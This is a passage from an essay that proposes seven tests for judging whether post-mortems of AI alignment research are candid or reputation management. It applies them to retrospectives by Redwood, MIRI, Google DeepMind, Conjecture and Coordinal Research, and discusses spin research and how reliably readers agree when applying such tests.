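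The post as a whole isn't performative humility, because it names errors and makes checkable promises, some of which the company kept. A few of its sentences would count as performative humility on their own, including the one readers are most likely to remember. It is probably fairest to say that the retrospective was candid about the research's usefulness but gave readers little information about its quality.

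Internal records from 2022 could change that verdict. If colleagues or reviewers had complained about unclear hypotheses before November, the retrospective left out a weakness that the company knew about. If nobody had, Conjecture reported what it knew and failed to notice this weakness. The original project plans would show whether "slower than expected" meant a few weeks' delay or the failure of a whole line of work. With Conjecture winding down, publishing such records would harm it much less now than in 2022, when it was raising money and hiring.

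## Tests for telling a candid post-mortem from reputation management

Conjecture's retrospective was open about several faults but silent about the one its critics cared about most, and nothing in its tone would have told a reader so. It would have helped more to ask what the company had originally promised and what figures supported its verdicts. Seven questions of this kind cover most of what went right or wrong in the retrospectives by Redwood, MIRI, Google DeepMind and Conjecture:

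1. Does the post quote the original aim from the original document?
2. Does it name at least one error that costs the author something?
3. Does it separate avoidable mistakes from bad luck?
4. Could an outsider reach the verdict from the data alone?
5. Has the author corrected any earlier document that overstated the results?
6. Does the new plan say what would count as its failure?
7. Do independent accounts agree?

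### Why each test is harder for an author with something to hide

A candid author can quote the original aim in five minutes. An author who has quietly lowered the target will find a paraphrase much more comfortable, because a quotation puts the old target next to the new one. This test can still miss a lowered target, since a team might quote the vaguest sentence of its proposal and leave out the numerical target two pages later. It can also wrongly flag a team that did exploratory work or whose proposal is confidential, though such a team can at least say that no public target existed.

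One test is whether the post-mortem admits an error that a funder or employer could hold against the author. "We polished our work too much" hardly qualifies, while Conjecture's admission that it had bent its research to please funders clearly does. Authors managing their reputations try to avoid this kind of harm. But even a painful-sounding admission may do an author little harm among readers who admire confession. The test is also unfair to a team that made a reasonable bet and lost.

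A mistake was avoidable if the team had information pointing the other way at the time, or could easily have got it. "The problem proved harder than expected" may describe bad luck, a bad decision or both, and the ambiguity helps an author who wants to hide a bad decision. An author can separate the causes by stating what the team knew and when. Even then, the author can still blame everything on luck, and outsiders rarely know enough to object. Some teams honestly can't tell why they failed. It would be wrong to push them into inventing a diagnosis, but they can describe the evidence that would settle the question.

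A retrospective passes the data test if an outsider who skipped its conclusions would draw roughly the same ones from the data. To allow this, it has to report the results, what the team compared them with, and how many things the team tried. Short of fraud, this is probably the hardest test to fake, since wording can't change a bad score. The main loophole is selective publication. Even good data may not show why something failed, as in Marks's dispute with Google DeepMind. The test also works poorly for conceptual research, since a failed theory may produce no data.

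Correcting an earlier document is also unpleasant, because people keep finding and citing it, and a notice at the top shows the overstatement to the readers it impressed. An author who mainly wants to look good would rather publish the humbler account separately and leave the original alone. But a team can easily pass this test with a vague notice, and a team that never overstated anything has nothing to correct.

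One test is whether the post-mortem says what would make the next plan a failure, which takes only a sentence ("we will stop if the error rate is still above 5% in June"). An author protecting a reputation will avoid giving critics a date and a number, and will prefer a plan that can only succeed or produce more lessons. The test is unfair to teams that have no new plan or can't sensibly set a threshold yet, and a team can pass it by choosing a threshold it is certain to meet. A pass is also provisional until the stated date, when someone has to check the result.

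The great advantage of independent accounts is that the post-mortem's author doesn't write them. But few accounts are fully independent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues supported Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly with parallel work by other researchers, including Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs at jobs such as detecting poor-quality datasets. Two of the five researchers behind that paper, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the Google DeepMind post, so the finding may well be right but isn't fully independent. Outsiders can also be wrong or hostile, and a small project may attract no outside account at all.

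### The four posts compared

The Google DeepMind column judges the March 2025 post and mentions the December one where it changes the answer.

| Test | Redwood, 2022 | MIRI, 2020 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Conjecture, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aim quoted | Partly: restated plainly, not quoted | Mostly: quotes the 2018 aims, leaves out the hopes | Partly: gives its prediction, but from no dated document | No: "slower than expected" has no starting point |
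| Costly error named | Yes: doubts its own main positive result | No: a costly verdict, but no error | Partly: the errors come only in December | Yes: research shaped for funders |
| Mistakes separated from luck | Mostly: lists poor choices, leaves the task's difficulty open | No: three causes left open | Partly: lists explanations without choosing | Partly: own choices and scarce funding, never weighed |
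| Data sufficient | Yes: rates and failures published | No: the research is private | Yes: critics could argue from the scores | Partly: research public, costs and targets missing |
| Earlier document corrected | Yes: notice on the old post | Partly: recalls its 2019 "steady progress" | Unclear: no particular paper shown to be overstated | Partly: plays down popular posts |
| New plan can fail | No: still "excited", no stopping point | Doesn't apply: no settled plan | Partly: says what would revive SAE work | No: "optimize even harder" |
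| Independent accounts agree | Mostly: on the result, less on the cause | Can't tell: outsiders never saw the work | Mostly: on the result, less on the cause | Partly: critics add a lack of rigour |

Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because several rows can reflect the same decision. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) does badly on several rows, but the decision to keep the research private accounts for at least two of them (the data and the independent accounts) and probably contributes to others. Counting each row as separate evidence against MIRI would repeat the error of treating five confessions by one author as five pieces of evidence.

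No post clearly passes the test of the new plan, though one sentence would be enough to pass. dmz came fairly close by listing questions for the next experiments, but didn't say which answers would make Redwood give up on adversarial training. Leahy and colleagues made promises that readers could check, but didn't say what would show that Conjecture's faster research was also failing.

Later evidence can change the assessment of a post-mortem. In December 2025, Google DeepMind admitted that it had relied too much on how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuilt a model's activations when judging them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. This makes Google DeepMind's admission more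 credible, because it shows that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well and still miss nearly all the features it was meant to find.

### A trial on a post-mortem from 2026

The tests are based on these four posts, so it's no surprise that they reveal something about them. A fairer trial would use a post that didn't influence the tests. LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* was little help because, as of May 2026, it listed three posts from that year, none of them about alignment research.

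Coordinal Research's post-mortem on the EA Forum is a suitable case for these tests. The start-up wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would describe an experiment, and Coordinal's system would write the code, run it and report the results. Co-founder Ronak Mehta wound the company down in 2026 and opened the post-mortem by saying that most start-ups fail and that this one had too.

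Mehta rewords the original aim in the post-mortem but links to the pitch that Coordinal Research posted on a funding site in 2025. The pitch listed three goals for the next three months: to improve the prototypes with feedback from researchers, to make the tools fully available to safety researchers, and to solve open questions posed by others in the field. Mehta covers the first two reasonably well, including a demonstration in which a friend couldn't work out the interface, but doesn't say whether the system ever answered anyone's open question, which was arguably the most important goal for safety. Few readers would notice this omission without opening the pitch.

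The pitch also expressed confidence that Coordinal could persuade grant-makers to support it within three months. Mehta reported that the early grant applications all failed, that Coordinal raised $125,000 as an investment instead, and that a large funder later turned down a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience. Someone looking for work, as Mehta was, had little to gain from publishing that reason. The post also admits that Mehta built for months without showing anyone, and should have produced results that funders could read six to ten months earlier. (One explanation, that Mehta's "internal bar is so high", is closer to a humblebrag.)

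Mehta separated personal mistakes from circumstances better than most of the larger organisations did. Mehta chose to work alone on three jobs. Leading AI companies also built similar tools faster than a small outsider could, which was mostly outside Mehta's control, though perhaps foreseeable.

The data test found a smaller problem. The best result in the post is a score on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. According to the summary, the average rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. In an appendix, Mehta adds that this was after "removing outliers", but doesn't say how many or whether they were high or low. Mehta had also tuned the system on the same seven tasks, over about 17 full runs and 77 shorter ones, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work. The improvement may be large and real, but readers can't recompute it.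 The tasks also don't measure safety research, which the pitch had promised to accelerate.

There was less evidence for the other tests. When the planned non-profit became a company, Mehta told donors on the funding site Manifund, but the post-mortem doesn't revisit the claims in the pitch. Mehta had no settled new plan to be held to. Both former co-founders saw the post before it went up, but nobody commented on it on the forum, so there was no independent account there to check it against. The co-founders' silence is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't confirm anything.

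The post looks candid, with one omission and one number to treat cautiously. The tests found both within minutes, and neither was visible from the tone. The tests were much less useful for judging a person closing a company than a team moving on to its next project, so several will probably give no result when no project follows the post-mortem.

A second post shows how specific admissions can distract from a missing result. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* is by the organiser of a programme in which participants would spend up to five weeks trying to solve the hard part of alignment. It attracted 298 applicants, started two weeks late, and had about 15 participants in the end. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, could not delegate the work, and lost several days to custom reviewing software. Next time, the organiser will promise feedback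 to only the first 50. These details are unflattering to the organiser and useful to anyone running a similar programme. But the organiser never says what the participants produced. If they produced nothing, a sentence saying so would have told readers more about the programme's aim than all the details about applications.

### The same result, written twice

Suppose that the team from the earlier example, whose training method was meant to reduce a chatbot's false statements, has found no significant improvement. Its retrospective might include this invented paragraph:

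> Over the past year we explored whether better training can make chatbots more honest. The gains on our headline measure were more modest than we had hoped, but users strongly preferred the new answers, and we saw promising signs on medical questions. We made plenty of mistakes. Above all, we learned how much depends on good measurement, and we are building our next programme on this insight.

A candid version of the same paragraph could read:

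> Our proposal said that the method would "cut false statements by at least 30%" compared with standard training, but it didn't. Our method produced 236 false statements in 2,000 answers, and standard training produced 242. That rules out the cut we promised, though not a small improvement. The method did better on medical questions, but we checked nine topics, so we put no weight on a good result in one. In March, one of us found a paper reporting that a very similar method had failed, and suggested a two-week replication. We decided against it and spent another $400,000. We also lost five weeks to a hardware fault, which delayed the result without changing it. All the answers are in the linked file. We have added a correction to our June post, which called the early results "very encouraging". We are now building a better honesty test, and we will drop it if two people using it still disagree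 on more than one answer in ten by next June.

Nothing in the first paragraph is false, but "more modest than we had hoped" suggests a gain, when the rates were 12.1% and 11.8% and chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 percentage points fewer false statements to 1.7 points more, so it excludes a 30% cut, which would have been about 3.6 points. The candid paragraph is more than twice as long, which is a drawback, but another team could use it to decide whether to try the method.

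It passes six of the tests if the linked file exists and the June post contains the correction. No paragraph can pass the seventh by itself, because that would require another lab to rerun the comparison or a former team member to confirm what happened in March.

### Would two readers agree?

Research on spin suggests that trained people can agree fairly well when they have clear criteria. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, two reviewers judged whether reports of heart trials contained spin, and their agreement gave a kappa of 0.77. The formula for kappa is:

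$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reviewer found spin in half the reports, a kappa of 0.77 would mean they agreed on nearly nine reports in ten.

Those reviewers had a failed primary outcome to start from and a classification that other researchers had already used, but readers of retrospectives often have neither. The medical checklists are also much more detailed than these seven tests. *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, a study of research on root canal treatment, used a framework with 21 criteria for abstracts and 28 for full papers, which its developers had settled through expert consensus. Nobody has measured how often readers agree when they apply the seven tests, or whether posts that pass are more complete.

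A study of whether readers agree when they apply these tests would have to choose its statistic carefully. Corrections to earlier documents, for example, are probably rare. Suppose two readers check 100 retrospectives for them and agree that 90 have none. In five of the other ten, only the first reader sees a correction, and in the remaining five, only the second does. The readers agree 90% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero, because two readers who nearly always answered "no" would agree about as often by chance. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), which compares how the three fill in a reporting checklist for rheumatology studies, uses Gwet's AC1 to avoid this problem. AC1 would be 0.89 in this example, but that is also a little misleading, because the readers never agreed on a correction. A study should therefore report the raw counts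 as well.

Readers also know whose post they are reading. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* covers 34 reports on assessing spin. Of these, 27 used several independent assessors, but only two hid details such as the author, funder or journal. Hiding the author of an alignment retrospective would be nearly impossible, because the field is small and readers can usually identify the team from the project. A reader who already admires Redwood or distrusts Conjecture will probably let that opinion decide the borderline cells. If two readers with opposite loyalties filled in the table separately, they would learn more from their disagreements than from a total score.

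*Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* rated trials on seven items. If failing one item out of seven is enough to label a post-mortem reputation management, hardly any will count as candid. A reader should use a failed test to decide what to ask the author next.

### Hindsight, secrecy and blame

Hindsight bias, the tendency to think we could have predicted an outcome once we know it, makes both authors and critics unreliable at telling mistakes from bad luck. An author who now finds a decision foolish may confess to it as a mistake even though it was a reasonable bet at the time.

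Documents from before the failure are the best protection against spin. Coordinal's pitch listed four likely causes of failure: the limits of current AI, the price of computing, researchers' reluctance to adopt the tools, and worries about helping the wrong people. It didn't mention the first lesson in the post-mortem, that large AI companies would build such tools anyway. This omission makes it more believable that Mehta learned that lesson from the project. The lesson may still have been foreseeable, and a critic who thinks it was obvious could look for someone who said so in 2025.

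Readers most often mistake a candid post-mortem for reputation management when it leaves out confidential material. Mehta chose not to describe the two co-founder splits in detail, presumably out of consideration for the people involved, and MIRI withheld research that it thought might be dangerous. Readers can't assume the missing material is favourable, but they can give credit to an author who says what is missing and why. They should also consider the teams that publish no retrospective, because marking down only the partly secret ones rewards teams for publishing nothing.

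Requiring a post-mortem to include a damaging error creates a different problem, because some readers just want a confession. Engineers who run large computer systems have tried to remove blame from their post-mortems. Rootly's *Automated Postmortem Tools that Boost Engineering Learning* (2026) describes the aim as understanding what failed and how to improve, and recommends collecting the data automatically because writing these reports by hand is tedious and inconsistent. Rootly is promoting such tools, so this is weak evidence that they work. Blameless reports still make sense, because people who expect punishment will leave things out.

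Research teams can't copy blameless post-mortems wholesale. After an outage, the system's records show what happened and when, and colleagues who were there can contradict the report. A research retrospective often has no such records behind it, and its readers include people who decide on the team's funding. If it also avoids blame, it may be reduced to "mistakes happened". A workable compromise is to name the decision and what the team knew at the time, but not whose idea it was. dmz did this when blaming Redwood's instructions rather than its contractors. Readers can help by accepting "we would make the same bet again" as an answer, if the author also gives the odds they saw at the time.

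### Authors who write to pass the tests

Authors can also use any published test to learn what readers will look for. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that automatic detectors can help authors with their writing as well as readers with their judgements. At best, an author runs a draft through a detector, sees that the conclusion leaves out the main result, and adds it. But an author can also reword the conclusion until the detector no longer flags it, without adding the result.

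Language models make it easier to pass these tests without being candid. Someone could give a model the seven tests and a page of notes and ask for a retrospective that passes. The model could write a regretful paragraph about an error that sounds damaging, and separate mistakes from bad luck. The tests for these two features rely most on what the author chooses to say, so they will probably lose their value first.

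The other tests depend on evidence outside the text. A model can write "all our data are in the linked file", but the file has to exist and contain the failed runs. The model can't add an aim to a proposal that somebody else archived two years ago, or make an independent lab get the same result. If an author responds to the tests by publishing the data and correcting the old post, then for the reader's purposes the author is no longer gaming them.

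A reader with ten minutes for a retrospective should probably start with the original announcement and the data, and read the self-criticism last.
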